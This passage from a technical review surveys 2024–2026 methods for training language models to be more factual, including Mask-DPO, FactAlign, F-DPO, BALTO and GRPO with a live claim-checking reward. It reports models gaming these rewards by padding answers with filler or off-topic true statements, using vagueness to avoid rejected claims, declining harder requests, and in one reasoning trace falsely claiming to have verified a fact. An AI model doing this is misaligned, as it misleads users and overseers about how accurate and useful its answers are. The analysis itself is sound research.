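Gaps in the reference corpus lower the score instead, by making true statements count as errors. Min and colleagues give the example of Hibo Wardere's memoir, *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today*. They found the book on Google Books, but Wikipedia did not mention it, so a correct statement about it would lower a biography's score.

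Min and colleagues found the problem to be modest in a small check, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found a larger gap when it checked the same biographies against both web search results and the subject's Wikipedia article. For an untrained Llama model, precision was 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with Wikipedia. The paper's counts imply that roughly 30% of the claims without support in Wikipedia had support on the web. For some of these claims, the search may have missed support in Wikipedia, since the verifier saw only short passages from each article. The ranking of the trained models also changed with the source, so a researcher could get a different winner by switching sources.

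In training, gaps in Wikipedia's coverage can outweigh a large difference in reliability. Suppose the verifier never accepts a false claim. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true, but Wikipedia covers only 40% of true claims of that kind, its chance of being marked as supported is 0.36. A claim with a 50% chance of being true, on a topic with 95% coverage, has a chance of 0.475, so it earns more reward on average despite being more likely to be false. As with other verifier errors, comparing responses to the same prompt removes only the part of this bias that they share, so it does not help when one response gives obscure details and another gives well-known ones.

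Verifiers can add to the bias by rejecting claims that the evidence supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a human check of VeriScore's labels. On claims where the two annotators agreed, 97% of the verifier's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

A supported claim can also be wrong because the corpus is wrong. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found that about 27% of the claims they examined in the main text of articles about notable people were not supported by the publicly accessible sources cited for them. Many of those claims may still be true, but Min and colleagues found a clear error in Wikipedia's coverage of Sajid Nadiadwala, who directed the film *Kick*. A table correctly listed one award for a debut director, while the text credited the film with "various" such awards. If the verifier is given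 only the text, a model that repeats the error gets credit for it.

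## Marking the faulty sentence instead of the whole answer (late 2024 to 2026)

A claim checker identifies which statements in an answer are false, but a DPO pair records only which of two answers scored higher. Training then treats every sentence of the preferred answer as good and every sentence of the rejected answer as bad. For example, if a model writes two four-sentence answers about Amelia Earhart, and the preferred one has three true sentences while the rejected one has two, training treats one false sentence as good and two true sentences as bad.

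| Answer | Sentence | True? | Push from DPO | Push from Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Earhart was an American pilot. | Yes | Up | Up |
| Preferred | She was born in Kansas. | Yes | Up | Up |
| Preferred | She flew solo across the Atlantic in 1932. | Yes | Up | Up |
| Preferred | She disappeared in 1939. | No | Up | None |
| Rejected | Earhart was born in Ohio. | No | Down | Down |
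| Rejected | She learned to fly in California. | Yes | Down | None |
| Rejected | She flew solo across the Atlantic in 1928. | No | Down | Down |
| Rejected | She disappeared in 1937. | Yes | Down | None |

On this preference pair, DPO shifts the probabilities of five of the eight sentences in the right direction and three in the wrong direction. The pair also trains the model to date Earhart's disappearance to 1939 instead of 1937.

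The DPO loss depends on $g(y)$, the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. Gu and colleagues point out that this is a sum over sentences:

$$g(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(s_i),\qquad g(s_i)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

Ordinary DPO on claim scores gives every sentence $s_i$ in an answer the same sign and weight, so it also reinforces false sentences in preferred answers and penalizes true sentences in rejected ones. Across many pairs, many of these errors cancel because true sentences appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, which is presumably why the method works at all. The remaining errors add noise to training, and there is more noise when the two answers have similar precision.

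### A label for each sentence

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, gave each sentence its own label. Their method builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response and no pairs. This suits sentences, since two answers rarely contain matching sentences to compare. Leaving out optional weights, the loss for a piece of text $u$ is

$$\ell(u)=\begin{cases}1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(u)-z]\big) & \text{if } u \text{ is good}\\ 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[z-g(u)]\big) & \text{if } u \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

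where $z$ is the average KL divergence from the reference model and serves as a baseline. FactAlign applies this loss to the whole response and to each of its $n$ sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(y)+\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(s_i)$$

A response counts as good if its F1@100, which balances precision against the number of supported claims, exceeds 0.75. A sentence counts as good only if the checker finds support for all its claims. When a good response contains a sentence with an unsupported claim, the response term trains the model to make that sentence more likely, while the sentence term trains it to make the sentence less likely. With the published settings ($\beta=0.1$ for responses and 0.5 for sentences), the sentence term starts out stronger only if the response has fewer than ten sentences.

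Training ran for three rounds. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 new prompts on each of LongFact's 38 topics, the current model answered them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo checked the claims against Wikipedia. Huang and Chen also mixed in UltraFeedback, a public set of general preference data. They tested three small models on LongFact, with an added request for as much detail as possible. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. The counts of unsupported claims below are estimates from the average precision and claim count.

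| Model, before → after | F1@100 | Precision | Claims | Unsupported claims | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 67 → 135 | 15 → 28 | 4.41 → 5.70 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 82 → 107 | 21 → 23 | 6.58 → 6.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 122 → 133 | 34 → 29 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

Gemma's large gain comes mostly from writing more. It makes twice as many claims at nearly the same precision, so it also makes almost twice as many unsupported ones. Only Llama makes fewer unsupported claims after training.

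The sentence labels improved precision. One round of training with response labels alone lowered Gemma's precision from 77.4% to 73.3%, while adding the sentence labels raised it to 78.4%. F1@100 was 73.1 without them and 77.1 with them.

The rise in Gemma's MT-Bench score is weaker evidence because the general preference data may account for much of it. Gemma had previously had only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Phi-3 and Llama, which their developers had already trained on preferences, gained at most 0.06 points. The factuality gain also depended on the general data. Without it, Gemma's answers became repetitive and F1@100 fell to 61.3 after one round. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found the same pattern, with an improvement in the released Llama model but a loss in its own retraining of Gemma without the general data.

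### Masking sentences in a DPO pair

Mask-DPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, keeps the pairs but drops the sentences that would get a wrong push:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{true } s_i\in y_w} g(s_i)\;-\sum_{\text{false } s_j\in y_l} g(s_j)\Big]\Big)$$

In the Earhart pair, five sentences remain, and training pushes all five in the right direction. The masked sentences stay in the context for later ones, so the model can learn to write a true sentence after a false one.

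The labels come from ANAH-v2, a model that compares each sentence with a reference document. Gu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, then formed training pairs from the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences. The 177 test questions covered topics absent from training. Because they had used ANAH-v2 both to choose the training pairs and to score the test answers, they also scored the test answers with FActScore.

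| Training | ANAH-v2 score | Correct / incorrect sentences, all answers | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 461 / 476 | 19.4% | 6.0 / 21.3 |
| DPO | 68.4% | 447 / 206 | 23.4% | 5.7 / 19.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 548 / 161 | 25.6% | 5.9 / 18.6 |

Masking accounts for about a third of the total gain on both ANAH-v2 and FActScore, but the total gain is much smaller on FActScore. Mask-DPO produced 23% more correct sentences than DPO but only 3% more supported claims. This may be because ANAH-v2 counts a sentence with no facts as correct, so filler raises the score.

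A published example fits this explanation. Asked what a hei-tiki is, the original model described a Māori pendant of carved greenstone, traditionally worn by women. The trained model's answer doesn't mention greenstone or women, uses the phrase "cultural heritage" three times, and ends with a sentence expressing hope that the explanation helps.

On biographies, which were not in the training data, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect claims fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. In the same test, the older FactTune method had almost the same precision and kept nearly all the correct claims. A reader who wants more information might reasonably prefer FactTune.

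The choice of labeller may matter as much as the mask. FactTune, trained on FActScore labels, scored 56.8% on ANAH-v2, while ordinary DPO trained on ANAH-v2's own labels scored 68.4%. Some of that difference must come from using ANAH-v2 both to label the training data and to score the results, because the two methods were less than a point apart on FActScore.

### Correcting pairs in the wrong order

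General preference data has a cruder problem, which is that the preferred answer is sometimes the less accurate one. A rater might prefer a confident, well-written answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital to a bare "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, call their remedy F-DPO. It gives each answer a single label, factual or not, and swaps the pair if only the rejected answer is factual. It then changes the loss to

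$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)-\lambda\Delta\,]\big)$$

where $\Delta=1$ if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not, and $\Delta=0$ otherwise. With $\Delta=0$ this is ordinary DPO.

The penalty $\lambda$, set to 100, makes training push harder and for longer on pairs that differ in factuality. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, the weight on a pair in ordinary DPO starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$ reaches 20. With the penalty, the weight is still above 0.99 at that point.

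In F-DPO, GPT-4o mini labels each answer from its own knowledge, without splitting it into claims or looking up evidence. It is instructed to fail an answer for any error, vague statement or missing critical fact, so an answer with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is entirely made up. The problem of sentences that mix true and false claims also remains.

The 45,000 training pairs come from the public Skywork preference data and from correct answers into which a language model inserted two or three errors. For testing, GPT-4o mini scored answers to held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Chaduvula and colleagues report the share of answers scoring below 5 as the hallucination rate, so the rate is a proportion of whole answers rather than of individual claims.

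| Model | Start | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO did better than DPO on all seven, and better than the starting model on all but Gemma-2-2B. The penalty usually helped more than the swapping. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered DPO's rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the penalty alone lowered it to 15.0%. But for Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone gave the best result, 6.4%.

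It is unclear how much of this improvement is in factual accuracy, and part of it may consist of refusing harmful requests. In one published example, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o mini gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that complied, citing illegality and ethics, and 9 to a refusal. GPT-4o mini also labelled the training data and scored the results, although its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample ($r=0.8$).

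### Agreement between imperfect metrics

Another way to clean up the pairs is to check them with a second metric. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) does this for summaries, where an error is anything the source document does not support. For each document, a model wrote two summaries with similar wording, so that they differed mainly in their facts. Two metrics that take little compute then scored both summaries. SBERTScore measures how close the summary's sentences are in meaning to the source, and SummaC estimates whether the source implies them. Ye and colleagues trained with DPO only on pairs that both metrics ranked the same way, which removed 27% to 37% of the data.

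If each metric ranks 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right about 94% of those. However, the filter does not remove errors that the metrics share, and the agreement rate does not show how common those errors are.

The test used a third metric, AlignScore, to score one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSUM) and Reddit posts (TL;DR). On news, the 2019-era model BART rose from 61.9 to 86.6, Llama-3.2-3B from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model from 82.5 to 83.2. Across 16 comparisons (four models, two datasets and two ways of generating pairs), training on two metrics without the filter beat the better single metric in 11. Adding the filter helped in 11 and hurt in five, with an average gain of 1.5 points that came mostly from three large improvements in BART and GPT-J on news. Training on one metric sometimes left a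 model worse than it started, which never happened with both, so agreement looks more useful as protection against a bad metric than as a reliable source of further gains.

Despite the agreement on facts, the trained models' summaries included less information. GPT-4o mini compared their overall quality with that of the starting model's summaries on 500 documents per dataset. The trained models' summaries won 39% to 51% of comparisons, and less than half in seven of eight cases. The reasons GPT-4o mini gave mostly concerned missing detail.

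### New topics and other abilities

Huang and Chen tested transfer by training Gemma on 19 of the LongFact topics and testing it on the other 19. Compared with general preference data alone, adding the factuality data raised F1@100 by 7.0 points on the training topics and 4.0 points on the new ones.

Mask-DPO benefited more from a wider range of topics than from more questions on each. Training on a third of the topics with three questions each gave 65.0%, while training on all the topics with one question each, the same number of questions in total, gave 69.0%. Gu and colleagues also split the training topics by their closeness to the test topics in Llama's internal representation. Training on the nearer half gave 73.4%, and training on the farther half gave 68.9%. They suggest that the model confuses related subjects, and that training on one subject also helps it tell neighbouring subjects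 apart.

They also argue that training changed what the model knows, not only what it tends to say, because the trained model's best answer out of 256 still scored higher than the original model's best (94.1% against 81.0%). But the gap was 23 points for a single answer, so sampling more answers removed over 40% of it. ANAH-v2 also picked the best answers, which would favour filler here too.

Mask-DPO is the only one of these four methods with results on maths and code. Its scores rose on GSM8K and GPQA (graduate-level science), fell slightly on two coding tests, and dropped from 52.7% to 47.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Gu and colleagues report no win rate or test of instruction-following. Their only check of text quality measured how predictable the answers were to GPT-2, an old language model. The new answers were more predictable, but generic sentences would be too.

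F-DPO's results varied outside its own test set. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. On AlpacaEval's ordinary requests, average helpfulness changed by −0.2 to +0.3 points out of ten. Qwen3-8B, the model that improved most on the original test, lost the most helpfulness on AlpacaEval, and its share of answers with low factuality scores rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Ye and colleagues tested only summarisation.

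### Marking single words during online training

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that on average only 2.8% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions were hallucinated, so a penalty on the whole answer falls mostly on correct text. In their method, a language model checks each claim against documents supplied with the question and locates the wrong words. If an answer misstates a fall in revenue as 11.4%, only that figure gets a penalty.

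Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1, and the tokens of supported claims evenly split a positive total equal in size to the total penalty. With three wrong tokens and 30 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.1. An answer without errors gets no reward, so adding safe claims to it doesn't increase its reward.

On the financial questions, 34.6% of Qwen3-8B's original answers were free of hallucinations. Training with GRPO, using the share of correct claims as the reward, raised this to 91.7%, and BALTO raised it to 92.5%. On a 100-point scale of how much information from the original model's answers was kept, GRPO scored 51.1 and BALTO 57.9, so finer marking preserved some detail but much was still lost. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the original model had the best combined score for faithfulness and information on two of the three test sets.

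Marking correct tokens as wrong did more damage than missing wrong ones. When Li and colleagues left a fifth of the wrong tokens unmarked, the share of clean answers fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When they marked a fifth of the correct tokens as wrong, it fell to 76.5%, and the information score dropped from 57.9 to 43.4. This matters for open-ended factuality training, where checkers often reject true claims. *FARCA* (2026) addresses such errors by giving less weight to less reliable verdicts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies the reward only to the words that state a claim, so that it doesn't affect the model's stated confidence.

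## Claim scores as a live reward (August 2025)

In BALTO, every question came with the documents needed to check its answer. For an open question, the checker has to search for evidence on each claim, which took too long for online training, where every step has to wait for the checks. *VeriFastScore* lists the work involved in VeriScore, the metric that checks verifiable claims against web search results. A typical response has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract claims, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifier, which together take about 100 seconds.

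Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, removed most of this delay in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They released it as a preprint in August 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using VeriScore's claim counts as a live reward. On six sets of fact-seeking questions, average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time.

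Wen, Lou and colleagues published an online method for long-form factuality in 2024, before the study by Chen and colleagues, which describes its own as the first. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, the policy split its own answers into claims, compared them with Wikipedia and rated how informative each one was. Reinforcement learning then applied a reward or penalty at the place in the text where each claim ended. The informativeness rating was meant to stop the policy from refusing to answer or writing only a few words. Chen and colleagues use a separate, stronger model as the checker, search the web, and also judge the answer as a whole.

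### Faster checks

Chen and colleagues kept VeriScore's steps but ran the work within each step in parallel. Their program sends all sentences of a response to the extracting model in one batch, starts all web searches without waiting for any to finish, and sends all claims to the verifier in another batch. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct do the extraction and verification. The average time per response fell from about two minutes to under five seconds. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar speedup in its own timing of VeriScore, from 234.5 seconds in series to 10.9 seconds in parallel.

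The training run samples four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. Checking these 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, but 22 hours at five seconds each.

Running the checks in parallel saves time, but at 23 claims per answer the run would still need nearly 370,000 web searches. The checker used 32 H100 GPUs, and the training itself used 40. That is a lot of hardware for a model with eight billion parameters, and it may explain why few groups had tried the approach.

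### Teaching the model to reason first

Chen and colleagues also studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, mostly on maths and code. Two of them were less accurate than comparable models without this training. DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Precision was lower on all six test sets. GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek-R1's answers to DeepSeek-V3's 55% of the time, and QwQ's to Qwen's 68% of the time.

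Chen and colleagues suspected that the reward was at fault, because maths and coding tasks don't reward a model for getting dates and names right. They set out to train a chain of thought for factual questions. They first tried to pick fact-seeking questions from real conversations, but the language model they used to sort them made too many mistakes. Instead, they used Llama 4 to generate 7,000 questions, modelled on real chatbot requests and on LongFact prompts outside the test set. One example is how saltwater barriers protect freshwater near the coast.

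SFT used 3,000 of the questions. The original model was given two handwritten examples of careful reasoning and wrote ten responses to each question, and the response with the highest precision was used for training. In one of the examples, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the chain of thought leaves open whether two or six people died in a related clash and ends with a plan to mention only "multiple casualties". This wording is honest, but its vagueness also raises precision. SFT raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

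### The three-part reward

Reinforcement learning used the other 4,000 questions. If $F$ is the number of supported claims in an answer and $T$ the total number of claims, the reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the original model's}]$$

The last term is $\mu$ if the judge prefers the answer and 0 otherwise. A response that does not separate its chain of thought from its answer in the required format gets a reward of −1 instead. Only the answer counts towards $F$ and $T$, so the reward does not penalise false statements in the chain of thought.

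The first term is factual precision with one added to the denominator. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also changes the policy's gain from writing more. A single supported claim scores only 0.5, while 50 out of 50 score 0.98. An extra claim raises the expected value of this term if its chance of being supported is higher than the current $F/(T+1)$. In the earlier example of five possible claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, plain precision is highest on average when the model states only the first. With the added one, stating the first three is best, with an expected score of 0.66 compared with 0.48 for the first alone. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also notes that this term favours more claims at equal precision.

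The second term rewards detail directly, to stop the policy from raising its precision with very short answers. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. Going from 5 to 10 supported claims adds 0.61 before multiplication by $\lambda$, while going from 45 to 50 adds 0.10.

Neither of these terms depends on the question. A model that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to everything would score highly on both. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an early experiment, when they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The answer correctly called Wildes an immigration attorney, said that further details were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of true statements about immigration law. It had high precision and plenty of detail but left out what Wildes is best known for, fighting John Lennon's deportation from the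 United States.

The third term is meant to stop this. The judge is the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which first writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether the policy's answer is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts, since the claim checker already does. Its verdict is yes or no, so if it approves all four answers to a prompt, or none, this term has no effect on that update.

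### How much the weights matter

As an illustration rather than a result from the study, suppose $\lambda=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$, and the policy writes two answers to the same question. The first is relevant and has 8 supported claims out of 10. The second is off-topic and has 40 supported claims out of 41. The judge approves only the first.

| | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Reward |
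|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant answer | 0.727 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.85 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.952 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.99 |

The off-topic answer gets the higher reward, so training would reinforce it. Nearly all of its lead comes from precision, and it would still score higher without the detail term. The relevant answer would score higher only if the relevance weight exceeded 0.24. At a weight of 0.1, the judge's approval can make up for only a small difference in precision. For example, an approved answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 beats an unapproved one with 33 out of 40, by 0.83 to 0.80 before the detail term.

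Most groups of answers are probably closer to this second case, in which the judge decides. The gap should be widest on subjects the model knows little about, such as the one in the Wildes question, because its relevant claims are often wrong there and changing the subject raises precision the most.

### Results with different weights

Chen and colleagues trained models with five versions of the reward. The table shows averages over the six test sets, and claim counts are per answer. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the original model's.

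| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
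| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The headline model uses $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$, so its reward has no separate term for detail. Its 23% increase in supported claims came from the other two terms and the rest of the training. Chen and colleagues consider $\lambda=0.01$ with $\mu=0.1$ equally reasonable for anyone who prefers longer answers with some related information.

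The model trained with a reward for detail but not relevance had the highest precision in the table. It made 63% more supported claims than the original model and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, so it would do very well on any score based only on claim counts. But GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had raised its precision and its number of supported claims by adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

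The weight of 0.01 had a surprisingly large effect. Going from 30 to 38 supported claims raises the detail term by only about 0.002, and this version of GRPO does not magnify small differences. The study gives one result for each setting, so some of the difference between these two models may be chance. But the fall in win rate fits a pattern, because more weight on detail also lowered it when the relevance term was present. With $\lambda=0.1$, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, and its win rate fell to 45.7%.

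Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate by 10.9 points but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. This is the best evidence in the study that a claim score can be a useful live reward if something else measures whether the answer addresses the question.

Chen and colleagues report that optimising for factuality alone taught the model to write much shorter answers. The results in the table do not show this brevity, since the precision-only model makes more supported claims than the original and many more than the SFT model. The extra one in the denominator may explain this, but none of the five runs used plain precision, so there is no direct test.

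### Length-matched pairs and the comparison with DPO

For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained the SFT model offline with DPO. The original model wrote ten responses to each of the 4,000 questions, again after seeing the two handwritten examples, and VeriScore checked them all. From each ten, the researchers chose the pair with the largest difference in precision that met two conditions. The difference had to be greater than 0.1, and the lengths of the preferred response, $l_c$, and the rejected one, $l_r$, had to satisfy

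$$\left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right|\le 0.1$$

If the rejected response has 400 words, for instance, the preferred one must have between 360 and 440. The researchers dropped any question without a suitable pair, which left about 3,700 pairs.

The length rule is meant to keep the model from learning to write shorter answers just because the more accurate responses tend to be short. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO also exploits length on two standard human preference datasets, though there it makes models more verbose. The minimum difference in precision removes many pairs that a few verifier errors could have put in the wrong order.

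The rule seems to have worked for length. After DPO, the model made 25.7 supported claims per answer, compared with 17.5 after SFT. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as the main GRPO model's 68.1%. But the win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for GRPO. Two responses of the same length can differ in how well they answer the question, and the pairs did not train the model to prefer the more relevant one.

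Much of this gap comes from the reward rather than the training method. The DPO pairs reflected only precision, while the headline GRPO model's reward also included the relevance term. The GRPO model trained on precision alone is a fairer comparison. It beat DPO on all three measures, but by much less, with a precision of 69.7%, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%. Of the 16.6-point difference in win rate, 5.7 points come from switching from DPO to precision-only GRPO and 10.9 from adding the relevance term.

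Even the 5.7 points may not all come from training online. The DPO pairs came from the original model and were restricted by the length rule, whereas GRPO learned from the current model's answers without that restriction. Chen and colleagues also did not try DPO on pairs that had to be similar in helpfulness as well as length, as FLAME's were. Their results therefore do not show that offline training on claim scores must make a model less helpful.

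Wen and colleagues also found an advantage for online training. Starting from the same Llama model, their method raised precision on biographies from 48.7% to 55.8%, while factuality tuning with DPO reached 50.6%. However, their reward included informativeness, which the DPO pairs did not. Their model declined more often, answering 79% of the biography requests instead of 84%, so part of the gain may come from skipping people who are harder to write about accurately.

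### Results on each test set

Results vary widely across the six sets of questions, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the table gives precision, the number of supported claims and, for the trained models, the win rate against the original model.

| Test set | Original model | DPO | GRPO (headline model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% / 36.8 | 79.7% / 32.4 / 47.2% | 79.4% / 37.2 / 65.2% |
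| FAVA | 48.3% / 30.7 | 70.5% / 26.6 / 33.7% | 70.3% / 30.8 / 51.3% |
| Alpaca Fact | 60.2% / 30.7 | 79.2% / 33.9 / 32.5% | 79.7% / 36.9 / 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% / 10.3 | 46.6% / 12.1 / 48.3% | 47.1% / 14.8 / 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% / 7.8 | 50.9% / 16.4 / 30.1% | 54.8% / 20.2 / 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% / 28.3 | 79.7% / 33.0 / 35.0% | 77.1% / 34.3 / 52.8% |

FAVA is a set of information-seeking questions whose answers draw on several sources. Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard contain questions on which language models make many mistakes. People also checked the questions in Factory.

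GRPO raised precision by 19 to 33 points on all six sets. The number of supported claims barely changed on LongFact and FAVA, so the average gain in detail comes from the other four. The win rate is highest on LongFact, the set that most resembles the training questions. On Alpaca Fact it is 50.4%, which is effectively a tie because sampling error alone is about six points either way.

Factory-Hard has the largest factual gains and the only win rate below 50%. Precision and the number of supported claims both more than doubled, yet GPT-4o chose the original model's answers slightly more often, although most of the claims in them lacked support. Confident errors may have misled GPT-4o. But Chen and colleagues also found more true claims and a lower win rate when they rewarded detail without relevance, and Factory-Hard's questions are the kind where changing the subject raises the reward most,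 so the relevance term may have been too weak here.

In one published example, the models were asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model gave a wrong founding date and founder, invented a figure for annual emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a Bellevue psychiatrist. The trained model correctly said that the hospital began in 1736 as an almshouse, and mentioned the busy emergency department without giving a number. It also added details, such as the street address, but it gave the address twice, and much of the remaining text was general praise, such as a sentence about the hospital's "critical role in urgent care". The new answer is much more trustworthy, but partly because it makes fewer claims that a checker could reject.

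### One family of checkers and no human ratings

Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the training reward and the test results, but with different models. The reward came from prompting Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the test scores came from the smaller extractor and verifier that Song and colleagues had fine-tuned. If the policy had only learned to exploit the Llama model's particular mistakes, testing with the other two models should have exposed some of this.

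Both versions, however, define a claim the same way, use the same search engine, and give false and unconfirmed statements the same label. They also give credit for any supported claim, relevant or not. A policy that learned to prefer facts that are easy to find online would do well on both. FActScore or another checker with a different source of evidence would have been a more independent test.

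Nobody rated the answers for accuracy or usefulness, whereas the 2023 factuality tuning study included a small human check of 25 responses per model. Human checks matter more here because online training gives a policy many more chances to find a checker's weaknesses. A precision gain of 23 points is too large to be explained by random verifier errors, but it is hard to say how much of it readers would notice.

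The evidence on helpfulness has a similar overlap. The relevance term and the win rate both come from a language model that compares the trained model's answer with the original model's, so training optimised almost the same measure as the test. The result is more convincing because training and testing used different judges. The training judge was the original model, a fairly weak judge that Chen and colleagues chose because it could write the comparison answer and judge it in one step. They did not try a stronger one. All six test sets consist of fact-seeking questions, so the 54.4% win rate does not show whether the model remained as good at maths, coding or creative writing.

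It is also unclear how much the chain of thought contributed, because the study does not include a model trained with the same reward to answer directly. Both the reasoning and the answers became longer early in training and then levelled off. In the Bellevue example, the trained model's reasoning includes a claim to have verified the hospital's address before, although it had no way to look anything up. Chen and colleagues used a larger Llama model to list the strategies in the trained model's reasoning, which included more summarising, explaining and comparing than is usual in reasoning about maths. They also had the larger model rate how helpful the reasoning was, but it gave nearly every example 9 out of 10, so they left the ratings out of their main results.

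## Two alternatives to rewarding precision (autumn 2025)

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept precision as the main part of their reward and added a relevance term to stop the model from changing the subject. Within about two months of their preprint, two other groups replaced the precision score. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reward an answer partly for including facts from a list prepared for each question. A group based mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI gives an answer one point if a verifier finds no error in it and zero otherwise.

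### A checklist of facts the model can already state

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, released in September 2025 and revised in 2026, assumes that a model learns its facts in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which ones to express. On this view, rewarding precision alone leads the model to state fewer of the facts it has learned. Baidu's method, KLCF, is meant to include more of those facts in the answer while still keeping out invented claims.

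Before training, the pretrained model, from the Qwen2.5 family, answers about 13,000 questions. A small model extracts the claims from its answers, and a larger one compares each claim with ten passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, after duplicates and unimportant details are removed, form the question's checklist. For the model with 14 billion parameters, each question had about 38 supported claims, and the checklist kept 11. The pretrained model has already produced every fact on the checklist, so training it to cover the list should not require it to learn anything new. That avoids the problem Lin and colleagues suspected in their document-assisted biographies.

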